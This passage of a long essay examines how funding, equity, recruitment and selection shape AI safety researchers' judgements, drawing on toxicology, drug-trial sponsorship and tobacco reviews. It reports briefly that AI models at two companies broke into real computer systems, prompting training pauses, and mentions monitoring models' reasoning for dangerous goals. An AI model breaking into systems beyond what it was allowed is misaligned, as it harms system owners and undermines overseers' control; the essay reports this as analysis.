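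Berg and colleagues suspect that people prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is more tangible, measurable and prestigious in the short term. They call these areas a local optimum, meaning a better strategy than the nearby alternatives but perhaps not the best overall. Survey respondents doubted that current research covered the range of plausible approaches or would solve alignment before AGI arrives.

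The survey had no question about why people found a direction promising, so the explanation is a guess. It also suits AE Studio, which pursues neglected approaches and says most of them would fall into the unpopular theory category. Respondents may simply have thought evaluations and interpretability were more likely to work. Their doubts about the field don't contradict this, since someone can think every available approach will probably fail and still give one better odds than another.

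Other experts are less impressed by the popular directions. Panellists who graded the leading companies on safety for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) questioned the reliance on interpretability and on monitoring a model's written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". A company that discovers a dangerous goal inside its model still has to remove the goal or decide not to release the model. The objection is sound, but preventing a problem usually requires detecting it first.

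In AE Studio's parallel survey of effective altruists, respondents rated AI risk 3.84 out of 5 on average for how promising it was as a cause, but guessed that their community would rate it 4.43. Their favourite causes were global health, animal welfare, and research on how to choose causes and give effectively. Berg and colleagues observed that the largest funding flows matched the guesses better than the community's actual views. They suggest that major funders care more about existential risk than the average member does, and that members mistake the funders' priorities for the community's.

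Part of this gap may exist because the survey excluded people who worked on technical alignment, while its question about the community included them. An accurate guess should therefore have been higher than the respondents' own average. This can't account for the whole gap, because even if everyone excluded had given AI risk the top rating, they would have to make up about half of the movement for the guess of 4.43 to be correct. Funding is only one possible reason for the remaining error. Members may have judged by what people discuss most on forums, or by whoever argues most confidently.

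### Does the field drift towards easy problems?

The theorist John Wentworth has made the most detailed argument that rewards distort the field. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth compares most safety researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

The argument starts with two imaginary graduates, Alice and Bob, who each have a few months of funding. Alice studies how to make a model reveal what it knows, even if someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check on it. Bob works on debate, in which two AI systems argue and a human decides who is right. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard but has no way to solve it, so she moves to governance. Bob has a modest result to show. Funders keep paying Bob because they can see progress, even though it is hard to measure how much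 the work improves humanity's chances.

Repeated decisions like these could change a field considerably. Suppose 100 newcomers choose hard problems and 100 choose easy ones, and every six months funders renew grants for half of the first group and 80% of the second. After three rounds, about 13 people will still be working on hard problems and 51 on easy ones, although nobody has changed their mind about which problems matter more. If funders instead made a single decision after 18 months, at the same renewal rates, 50 and 80 would remain.

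Wentworth expects companies to select safety advisers in a similar way. An executive who wants to build AGI first will choose one whose theory allows it, either for political cover or through honest self-deception.

Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation. He argues that newcomers also "flinch away" from a hard problem when they can't see how to begin, then find a reason to work on something easier. They might say that their work will help with near-term systems, which can then solve the rest. Wentworth blames recruitment through student clubs, which he thinks attracts undergraduates who lack the technical background for the hardest problems. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the ability and mathematical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

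Wentworth concedes that the same selection would occur even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. The story of Alice and Bob therefore can't show that the field has gone wrong. Whether it has depends on which problems matter, and Wentworth assumes an answer to that in the essay and defends it elsewhere.

Many replies to *The Field of AI Alignment* dispute that judgement. One critic noted that theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, so a researcher who refuses to give up may spend years on an irrelevant problem or a doomed approach. The critic guessed that this had done as much damage as the attraction of easy work. Others said that theory lacks feedback, so an early mistake in a long chain of abstract reasoning can go unnoticed, whereas experimenters find out fairly soon when an idea fails.

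The researcher Leo Gao compared safety research with the development of AI. Critics used to say that neural networks imitated language without making progress towards real understanding, and they were largely wrong. Gao suggested that interpretability might similarly turn out to be the beginning of a solution. Wentworth largely accepted this, adding that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long. This is a large concession, because interpretability is the biggest category of safety research at the main conferences. Gao's comparison also gives Wentworth some support, because peers in AI were poor judges of what would matter. Gao recalled that many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and that a now-famous paper on scaling went almost unnoticed.

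Easier projects may also be useful training. When a physics doctoral student asked how to enter the field, one person recommended MATS, even if the project turned out to be useless, because fellows learn about many agendas and argue over which ones matter. Another replied that the programme would use up the student's motivation and create pressure to do work that looks good on the next grant application.

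Wentworth's claims about recruitment fit MATS poorly. Only about 20% of fellows in its previous four or so programmes were undergraduates, and student groups ranked sixth among its sources of applicants. The claim about short grants has better support. One researcher wrote that almost all junior people have an incentive to "paper grind" for too long, and reported personally doing it for longer because short grants required visible progress. Someone replying on behalf of MATS agreed that some fellows should have one or two years to explore without a six-month deadline. These are individual accounts from people with direct experience of the pressure.

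The evidence for flinching is weaker. One reader doubted that it happens, since researchers can win respect by pointing out new difficulties. Others were sure they had often seen it. Wentworth also says that someone who loses one excuse will promptly find another. By that standard, a researcher who has good reasons for choosing an easier problem has no way to prove it.

The low standing of theory may have a different cause. One theorist said that when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which pioneered agent foundations, more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach must also fail. If so, they were responding to evidence about the agenda, though perhaps too strongly.

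Coefficient Giving's recent grants are some evidence against the idea that funders pay only for quick results. The largest might not reassure Wentworth, however, because it went to Resolution, whose leader, Irving, is one of the inventors of debate, the technique Bob works on in the story.

### How the community recruits and forms its members

Rewards affect people before they get their first grant or job. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examined how people enter the field and learn what it values in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They treat those who combine effective altruism, concern about existential risk and technical AI research as a single community with its own ways of producing knowledge. They analyze four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

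The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* (a 2014 book about the dangers of advanced AI) and follows debates on forums. The student decides to work on reducing AI risk, takes a job at a company that builds language models, and reads safety papers on the same forums after work. One community has supplied the student's moral goals, career plan and reading. Ahmed and colleagues argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other in this way. In 2022, money from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried strengthened many of the community's projects, and the community kept thriving after his company went bankrupt.

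MATS's figures on applicant sources support part of this description. After personal recommendations and posts on the social network X, the main sources were introductory AI safety courses, LessWrong and 80,000 Hours. People who enter through these sources have probably met the community's main arguments before they apply.

AI safety recruits through friends, courses and shared reading, as most professions do, and medical students also learn a set of values as well as anatomy. But safety researchers may have had to convince fewer outsiders than members of other professions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, leaving behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths. That argument was easier to make a few years ago. Two conferences accepted nearly a thousand safety papers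 in 2026, so many safety researchers now have to satisfy reviewers from outside the community.

Ahmed and colleagues describe practices but don't measure how anyone's views changed. The imaginary student may have joined the group because they were already worried about AI. The account also doesn't show that the community is wrong, since people can learn true things from their friends.

### Telling a distorting reward from a sensible one

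A reward is sensible if the work it favours tends to prove useful later, and distorting if researchers would have done more good by ignoring it. It is impossible to tell which just from how popular an agenda is or who pays for it. For example, training on human feedback was useful to companies and also made their models less likely to give offensive answers, so there were both commercial and safety reasons to work on it.

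An experiment with grants could provide better evidence. A funder could randomly give half of a group of promising applicants three years of unconditional money and the other half six-month grants that depend on results. If those with long grants chose harder problems, short grants must have been steering people away from them. To judge whether that was bad, experts could rate the work several years later without knowing which kind of grant had paid for it. They should also compare the best work from each group, because an average rating would miss the value of long grants if they produced only a few good results but those were exceptional.

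Past research could provide an easier test. Someone could take the safety papers of 2022, record how many citations and prizes each one received in its first year, and check which methods developers were using four years later. However, this test would favour work with immediate uses over theory about systems that don't exist yet.

The field's response to failure would also be informative. A well-functioning field should move people and money away from an agenda that produces disappointing results, even if the agenda still yields plenty of papers. Outsiders can't see whether this happens unless they know about the failures, so several of Wentworth's readers urged researchers to write up failed projects. Alice's discovery of why her problem is so hard would then count as a result that a funder could pay for.

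## Financial interest and expert judgement in toxicology, medicine and AI

An expert has a financial interest in a question when the money they receive depends on their conclusion. For example, a toxicologist who owns shares in a pesticide company could lose money by concluding that its pesticide causes cancer. A grant for interpretability is different because it pays a researcher to study the topic, whatever they find.

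Company staff may also sound reassuring for reasons other than money. Suppose four employees of an AI company all say that its new model is safe to release. Ana owns stock that would lose value if the company delayed, and she sincerely finds the reassuring evidence more convincing than she otherwise would. Ben knows the model failed its tests and is lying, which is fraud. Carla owns no stock, but she trusts the colleagues who ran the tests and would feel disloyal if she doubted them. Dev has read unpublished results that really are good. An outsider hears the same claim from all four, so a disagreement between company staff and everyone else does not show that money caused the disagreement.

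### Judging chemicals and nuclear waste

Toxicologists, like AI safety researchers, often have to judge a danger without a decisive experiment. They can't deliberately poison people, so they extrapolate from animals. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarises a survey of 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic published the survey in full in 1992.

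Industry toxicologists saw chemicals as more benign than university and government toxicologists did. They were also somewhat more confident that animal tests in general predict human health effects. But when asked about a test that had found evidence of cancer, they tended to be less confident than the other toxicologists that the result applied to people. The public, by contrast, became much more confident when an animal study found evidence of cancer.

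Industry toxicologists therefore seemed to trust a method more when its result suited their employers. Inside knowledge could produce the same pattern, because toxicologists who had seen many rats develop tumours only at enormous doses would have good reason to doubt the next alarming result. Neil and colleagues call the difference an "affiliation bias" and describe it as a natural outgrowth of ambiguous science, but do not report its size.

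The link with employer also appeared in two other countries. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1995), in *Intuitive toxicology II*, found that Canadian toxicologists' technical judgements were associated with their affiliation, but also with their gender and worldview. *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, a survey of the British Toxicology Society, reports that members in industry viewed chemicals more favourably than academics did. Members also evaluated summaries of animal studies and disagreed considerably about how toxic the chemicals were. Because they disagreed even when reading the same summary, differences in information can't fully explain their views.

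Barke and Jenkins‐Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, compared 1,011 scientists and engineers by discipline and workplace. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Independently of discipline, scientists in universities or in state and local government saw greater risks than those who worked for private laboratories or federal organisations, or as business consultants. These differences were statistically significant, but with 1,011 people in two equal groups, a gap of only about 0.12 standard deviations would be enough to reach significance.

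A federal salary doesn't give scientists a stake in a nuclear company, so the result for federal scientists seems to reflect the influence of their institution, or how it hires, more than personal profit. Experts' views can vary with their employer even when they have no financial stake in the question.

### How sponsored drug trials favour the sponsor

Medicine has much better data on how funding relates to results, because most clinical trial reports state who paid for the trial. In the 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

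Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The review included only four papers on harmful side effects, and it was unclear from them whether sponsorship made any difference.

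Careless methods don't seem to explain the gap. The reviewers found no difference in how well the two kinds of study randomised patients, and sponsored studies more often had satisfactory blinding, meaning that people did not know who was receiving which treatment. According to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), the reviewers suggested that sponsors can influence results in subtler ways, including how they frame the question, design the study and analyse the data.

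A company can, for example, test its new painkiller against a weak comparator, such as a placebo or an older painkiller at too low a dose. The new drug will probably do better even if the trial is flawless by the usual standards.

Leaving trials unpublished can have an equally large effect. Suppose a company and a public funder each run 100 trials, and 50 of each set favour the drug. The public funder publishes all its trials, while the company leaves out 20 of its 50 unfavourable ones. Favourable results then make up 50 of the company's 80 published trials, or 62.5%, compared with 50% for the public funder. The ratio is 1.25, almost the same as in the Cochrane review, even though every published trial is honest. Trial registration makes such omissions harder to hide. Sponsors can also restrict what university researchers publish, and Devji and Busse (2017), in *Cochrane in CORR®: Industry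 Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, say that contracts limiting academic authors' independence are common.

Companies may pay mainly for trials of products that already look promising, so their higher success rate may partly reflect good judgement. But Cochrane's review also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies (risk ratio 0.83). Good judgement about products can't easily explain this, because having a better drug is no reason to describe the results less accurately. If conclusions matched results in 90 of every 100 independent studies, they would match in only about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones.

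Smaller comparisons can easily miss an effect of this size. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of 67 trials of ingredients added to infant formula, found no significant link between funding and conclusions. Yet 32 of the 40 industry-funded trials (80%) had positive conclusions, compared with 7 of the 11 with other funding (64%), a ratio of 1.26. The remaining 16 did not declare a source. The result is compatible with either no effect or the effect that Lundh and colleagues found.

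It may also matter whether industry is the only funder. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 highly cited trials that industry had funded at least in part. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those that also had other funders. Favourable results may have helped these trials attract citations, so both figures are probably higher than for trials in general.

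### Reviews of passive smoking

In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published the most extreme result of this kind. They found 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995 on whether passive smoking harms health, and checked whether the authors had ties to the tobacco industry. Of the 31 reviews by authors with such ties, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%).

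BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with industry ties were "88 times more likely" to conclude that passive smoking is harmless. That misreads an odds ratio. Odds are the number of cases in which something happened divided by the number in which it didn't. The odds of calling passive smoking harmless were 29 to 2 for authors with ties and 10 to 65 for those without. The ratio between them is about 94, and Barnes and Bero's figure of 88 also took other features of the reviews into account. Measured by probability instead of odds, authors with ties were about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion.

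That is still far larger than the effect in drug trials. A reviewer has more freedom than someone running a trial, because the reviewer chooses which studies to include and how much weight to give each. Few of the 106 reviews followed a systematic procedure. The tobacco industry also chose whom to pay, so the comparison can't show how many authors changed their minds after receiving money. Three-quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding, which made the pattern hard for readers to notice at the time.

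Companies also influenced the content of articles and where they appeared. *Sponsored symposia on environmental tobacco smoke* (1994) compared papers from industry-sponsored meetings with journal articles. Of the symposium papers, 46% agreed with the industry's position and only 22% disclosed their funding, compared with 20% and 60% of the journal articles. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* traces one review funded by the tobacco company Philip Morris. The draft called secondhand smoke an independent risk factor for sudden infant death, but after company executives commented on it, the published version described the evidence as weaker.

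Estimating the risk from AI is more like writing one of these reviews than running a drug trial. The person making the estimate combines scattered evidence without a fixed procedure and can weight it as they like. Financial interests could therefore easily influence the estimate, though this doesn't show that they have.

### Staff equity at AI companies

Anthropic's listing on the Nasdaq in November 2026 showed how large a financial interest in AI can be. Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held equity worth $232 billion (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, but the amounts vary greatly with when people joined. At least 400 early hires were due to have $100 million or more (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*).

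*Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) put the cofounders' combined holdings at about $200 billion shortly before the listing, or roughly $29 billion each. The cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledge reduces their personal gain from the company's success, but they still have reasons to want it, because each would keep nearly $6 billion at that valuation and a higher share price would give them more to donate.

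OpenAI is preparing its own listing, reportedly at a valuation above $1 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Its staff can also hold equity.

The value of this stock does not depend directly on anyone's risk estimate. An employee with $40 million in shares loses nothing by privately thinking that AI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, but would lose $10 million if a government imposed a pause and the share price fell by a quarter. Equity is therefore less likely to bias views about the size of the danger than views about remedies, such as whether to slow down or whether it is better for a careful company to stay in the lead.

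Anthropic treats financial interest as a possible problem for oversight. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, describes a trust that can elect a majority of the company's directors and whose trustees are supposed to be "financially disinterested". But according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz also complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Companies write such documents for investors and regulators, so the tone is weak evidence of what the staff believe.

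Outsiders can rarely see how large a financial stake a researcher has. A safety paper normally names its authors' employers, but an affiliation looks the same whether someone joined in 2023 or last month. Public statements also vary in what they disclose. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. He named both employers in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) but did not mention whether he held Anthropic stock. Readers of a medical journal would usually expect that information.

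### The resignations and appeals of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon disclosed his equity. He had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, and he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after about four months, writing that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". In Mills (2026), *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic stock would have vested. He still held stock in OpenAI, which he had criticised just as publicly.

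Giving up money is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. His account of his colleagues' motives focuses on competition rather than money. He said Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but expected the pressure to make it cut corners eventually.

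David Robinson resigned from OpenAI soon after leading the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches. He told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*). A company could have that habit without anyone thinking about their shares, especially if it had worked well in the past.

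On 8 October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio asked researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), an open letter, he admitted that he had played down the dangers for years through "motivated reasoning", so that he could keep doing work he loved. Experts rarely describe so directly how an interest biased their judgement, but his interest was not financial. Researchers with no equity may be just as reluctant to believe that their life's work is harmful.

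Bengio has something to gain too. In the letter, he invites readers to join LawZero, the non-profit he founded, and says that Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to its work. He stresses that it answers to no shareholders, but it still needs staff and government money, and both are easier to get if people think the companies are dangerous. To his credit, he mentions the funding openly and accepts that people have real reasons to stay at the companies, such as better information and more resources.

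The companies reject the suggestion that they neglect safety. OpenAI replied to Robinson that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). Shortly before Coxon resigned, Anthropic said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension" (Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more powerful models usually follow users' intentions better.

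The two companies' conduct supports both sides. Each paused some training while investigating incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. But Nolan also reports that OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

### Employees who are more worried than their equity would suggest

Anthropic's Evan Hubinger puts the risk of extinction above 10%, which suggests that equity does not simply make people complacent. Hubinger also wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

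Like Hubinger, Samuel Marks leads a safety team at Anthropic. He wrote that among AI developers, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff probably hold more equity than junior staff, so this is the opposite of what we would expect if equity simply made people less concerned. But this is only one person's impression, and many of the most senior people at Anthropic joined because they were already worried. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies also signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

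Hubinger's estimate might be even higher without the equity, but nothing in the public record supports that. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, points out that Hubinger had been working on these dangers for almost a decade, since long before language models made anyone rich. The financial interest therefore can't have produced Hubinger's conviction, which came first. It might still affect what Hubinger does about the danger, such as staying at the company when Coxon left, but inside knowledge, loyalty or an honest belief in the value of the work would explain that decision equally well.

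High estimates can also be profitable. Sceptics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful, an accusation Coxon anticipated when he wrote that his warning was not a "marketing stunt". Hubinger's team becomes more important to Anthropic if alignment is urgent and unsolved. Safety organisations also depend on people believing this. Few of the people Coefficient Giving pays to work on AI safety would keep their jobs if everyone decided the risk was negligible. Their salaries are tiny compared with a $100 million shareholding, but losing a salary may matter more to someone without savings than losing part of a fortune would to a wealthy shareholder.

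Attributing low estimates to equity and high ones to marketing or fundraising explains nothing, because it fits every possible answer. A useful hypothesis has to predict in advance which people will be more worried. One such prediction is that industry staff will be less worried than academics. This held for toxicologists in the United States and Britain, but among AI researchers, Grace and colleagues found the same median extinction estimate in both sectors. They made that comparison in 2023, before Anthropic's listing, and grouped companies that build the most advanced models with many that don't.

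Neither Grace and colleagues nor Field compared people by how much equity they held, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared its experts by profession, so their results can't show whether people with larger shareholdings give lower risk estimates. An anonymous survey inside a company could test this by comparing people who did the same job but joined a few weeks apart, just before and just after a sharp rise in the company's valuation. New employees often receive a set dollar value of stock, so the earlier group would have received many more shares. If the two groups later gave different risk estimates or disagreed about a pause, the difference in their shareholdings would be a likely reason.

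## Selection or influence: two explanations of the same correlation

When people in the same job hold similar views about AI, the cause may be selection or influence. Selection means that people who already held those views entered the job, or employers hired them for it. Influence means that the job, a funder or a community changed their views. The difference matters to anyone deciding how far to trust a group. If selection explains why a company's staff give low risk estimates, the same people would probably give low estimates at a university too. If influence explains it, they would have ended up with different estimates in a different career.

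### Two histories that end in the same survey

Suppose 1,000 people enter the field. Half put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and half put it at 2%, so the average is 11%. An AI company hires 10% of the worried half and 30% of the unworried half. A safety organisation hires 30% of the worried half and 2% of the unworried half.

| Employer | Staff at 20% | Staff at 2% | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
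| AI company | 50 | 150 | 6.5% |
| Safety organisation | 150 | 10 | 18.9% |

The company's average is (50 × 20 + 150 × 2) / 200 = 6.5%, and the safety organisation's is (150 × 20 + 10 × 2) / 160, or about 18.9%. Nobody changed their mind, but the safety organisation's average is almost three times the company's.

Now suppose that both employers had hired as many people as before, but by lot. The company starts with 100 people at 20% and 100 at 2%, and the safety organisation with 80 of each, so both average 11%. Over the next two years, 50 of the worried people at the company adopt their colleagues' estimate of 2%, and 70 of the unworried people at the safety organisation adopt the 20% estimate. The company now has 50 worried and 150 unworried staff, and the safety organisation has 150 and 10, the same as before.

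A survey at that point would collect the same 360 answers under either history, so no analysis could show which had happened. Surveying more people of the same kind wouldn't help. Real workplaces probably combine selection and influence, for example by hiring people who are mildly sceptical and then making them more so.

### What would tell them apart

The simplest test is to ask people for a risk estimate on their first day and every year after that. If selection explained the whole difference, the two groups would average 6.5% and 18.9% from the start and stay there, whereas if influence explained it, both would start at 11% and then diverge.

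Such a study has to track people who leave. If half of the company's 50 worried employees resigned and everyone else stayed, its average would fall from 6.5% to about 4.6%, and anyone who surveyed only the remaining staff could mistake those departures for influence. A gap on the first day doesn't fully prove selection either, because some applicants may have adopted an employer's views while preparing to apply.

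Job changes are informative because they show the same person in two settings, but the order of events matters. Someone who becomes more worried after joining a safety organisation may have learned from new colleagues, whereas someone who left a company because they had already become worried is a case of selection.

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, used publication records from 2000 to 2020 to study AI researchers who moved from universities to industry. Researchers who worked on deep learning or who were cited more were more likely to move, so the movers already differed from those who stayed. The team then matched each mover with an academic of the same gender and main field who had a similar record of papers and citations. The movers at first gained citations compared with these academics, but the gain shrank the longer they stayed in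 industry.

Citations don't measure anyone's risk estimate, but a study could use the same design with risk estimates instead. Comparing changes in those estimates, rather than their levels, would remove any fixed difference between a researcher who moves to a company and the one they are paired with. Their views could still have been heading in different directions before the move, since someone whose worries were already fading may be more likely to accept a company's offer.

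Random assignment would separate selection from influence. A fellowship with more good applicants than places could draw lots among those who narrowly qualified, then two years later ask winners and losers for a risk estimate. The analysis would have to count winners who declined their place as winners, because they may hold different views from those who accepted.

### Friends, co-authors and shared news

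Networks of colleagues raise the same difficulty. Connected people can behave alike because they form ties with others who resemble them (homophily), because they copy one another (contagion), and because their own characteristics affect what they do. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed that observational data cannot in general separate these reasons without strong assumptions.

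*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds another alternative to influence, a shared environment. Two co-authors who both become more worried in the same month may have seen the same alarming test of a new model. Statistical controls seldom solve the problem, because they require extremely detailed and expensive data on everything that brings people together.

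Copying can make temperament look like a cause when it isn't one. Shalizi and Thomas found that simple imitation can produce substantial correlations between people's lasting traits and their choices, even when the traits have no natural connection to the choices. For example, suppose people who tolerate ambiguity mostly befriend one another, and a popular member of their circle happens to take up theory work. If friends copy friends, theory work will become common among people who tolerate ambiguity. If the popular member had chosen interpretability, a survey would have linked the same trait to interpretability instead. Some of the small correlations that Sulik and colleagues found among psychologists could have arisen this way.

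### The same data in different hands

Researchers with different views usually also study different evidence. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) avoided this problem by using an experiment in which everyone had the same data. The experiment came from *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), in which teams of social scientists tested whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the participants said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed.

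Borjas and Breznau analysed 1,253 statistical models from 158 researchers in 71 teams. They classed nine teams as anti-immigration, 31 as pro-immigration and the rest as moderate. Their measure was the average marginal effect, the change in support for social programmes that a model predicts when immigration rises. A positive number means immigration increases support.

The average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. Controlling for discipline, statistical skill, experience and team size widened the gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams from 0.033 to 0.085 (p = 0.008). The adjusted gap is large enough to move an estimate from the 16th to the 63rd percentile. Five design choices accounted for about two-thirds of it. They included whether to measure immigration by the foreign-born share of the population or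 by annual net migration, and whether to use the 2016 survey round.

Breznau and colleagues originally concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain their results, but the regression held the teams' design choices fixed. Whatever the data show, Borjas and Breznau are right in principle that this hides any effect politics has on results through those choices.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) quickly challenged the new result in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They objected that the analysis had effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis. The regression compared teams within the same disciplinary category, and each of these four was alone in its category, so it had nothing to compare them with. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories to bring the four teams back in, the effect was no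 longer statistically significant. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, they also tried 84 models, and only the original and two close variants showed a significant effect.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that the alleged coding error did not exist and that nothing in the comment required them to change their conclusions. In a preprint of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) added that their critics had rechecked more than ten studies and declared every one fragile, which might be a sign of bias. The statistician Andrew Gelman, unimpressed by the reply's statistics, pointed out in *The new rule in economics* that the original paper starred results with p below 0.10, not the usual 0.05, and that a table in the reply extended the stars to p below 0.20.

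Other objections concern the task itself. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, noted that teams could choose among six measures of support for the welfare state, from pensions to housing, and at least two measures of immigration. The teams were therefore testing several hypotheses, and some of their disagreement was about what the question meant. It is also unclear which answer a supporter of immigration would want. One reader of the blog post observed that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will weaken support for the welfare state.

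The finding is too fragile to rely on. The unadjusted gap is small, only nine teams opposed immigration, and the result depends on how the analysts classify the disciplines of four other teams.

Two older experiments that Borjas and Breznau describe give better evidence, because they randomly assigned what participants read. In the first, psychologists each reviewed one of two manuscripts that were identical except for the conclusion, which presented student activists as either better or worse off than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated the paper more highly when it presented the activists as better off. In the second, Norwegian researchers rated the quality of the same research design higher when its conclusion favoured left-liberal views. Safety researchers could easily run a similar test with two versions of a paper on, say, whether a model is deceptive.

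If prior views affect how people analyse or judge evidence, selection can lead to influence. An organisation that hires people with one view will tend to produce and praise evidence for it, and a newcomer who reads that evidence with an open mind may be persuaded.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck claimed that a new scientific truth triumphs because "its opponents eventually die". *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this idea by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. It compared 3,076 subfields they had worked in with similar subfields whose leading scientist had survived.

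A leader's death can come close to a random experiment, because its cause usually has nothing to do with how promising the subfield looks. The argument is strongest for the 185 scientists who died suddenly, since their colleagues couldn't prepare. The pattern was similar whether a death was sudden or expected, and the two groups of subfields had followed similar paths before the deaths.

After a scientist died, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written about 11% of the papers, so in a subfield with 100 papers a year, their output would fall from 11 to about 9, while other people's would rise from 89 to about 97. The total would rise by about 5%, which matches the study's overall estimate of 5.2%, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

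The extra papers came mostly from researchers in other fields, not from the dead scientist's rivals. These papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the leading scientists had used their control of grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. Fewer newcomers arrived where the dead scientist's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication.

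The leading scientists had influenced their subfields by affecting who entered. Their deaths brought in different people, and the study has no evidence that anyone already working there changed their mind. AI safety also has a few very prominent figures, and newcomers could be avoiding agendas that those figures dominate or have dismissed. But Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences. AI safety is much younger, and many of its debates take place on public forums that anyone can join.

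### How weak methods can spread without anyone intending it

Selection can act on methods as well as on people. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) built a computer model of 100 laboratories that compete to publish. No laboratory in the model cheats or adjusts its work to win rewards.

1. Each laboratory has a level of effort, e, from 1 to 100, which represents how carefully it works. Careful work is slow, so in each time step a laboratory starts a study with probability h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e.
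2. The laboratory picks a new hypothesis, which is true with probability b = 0.1.
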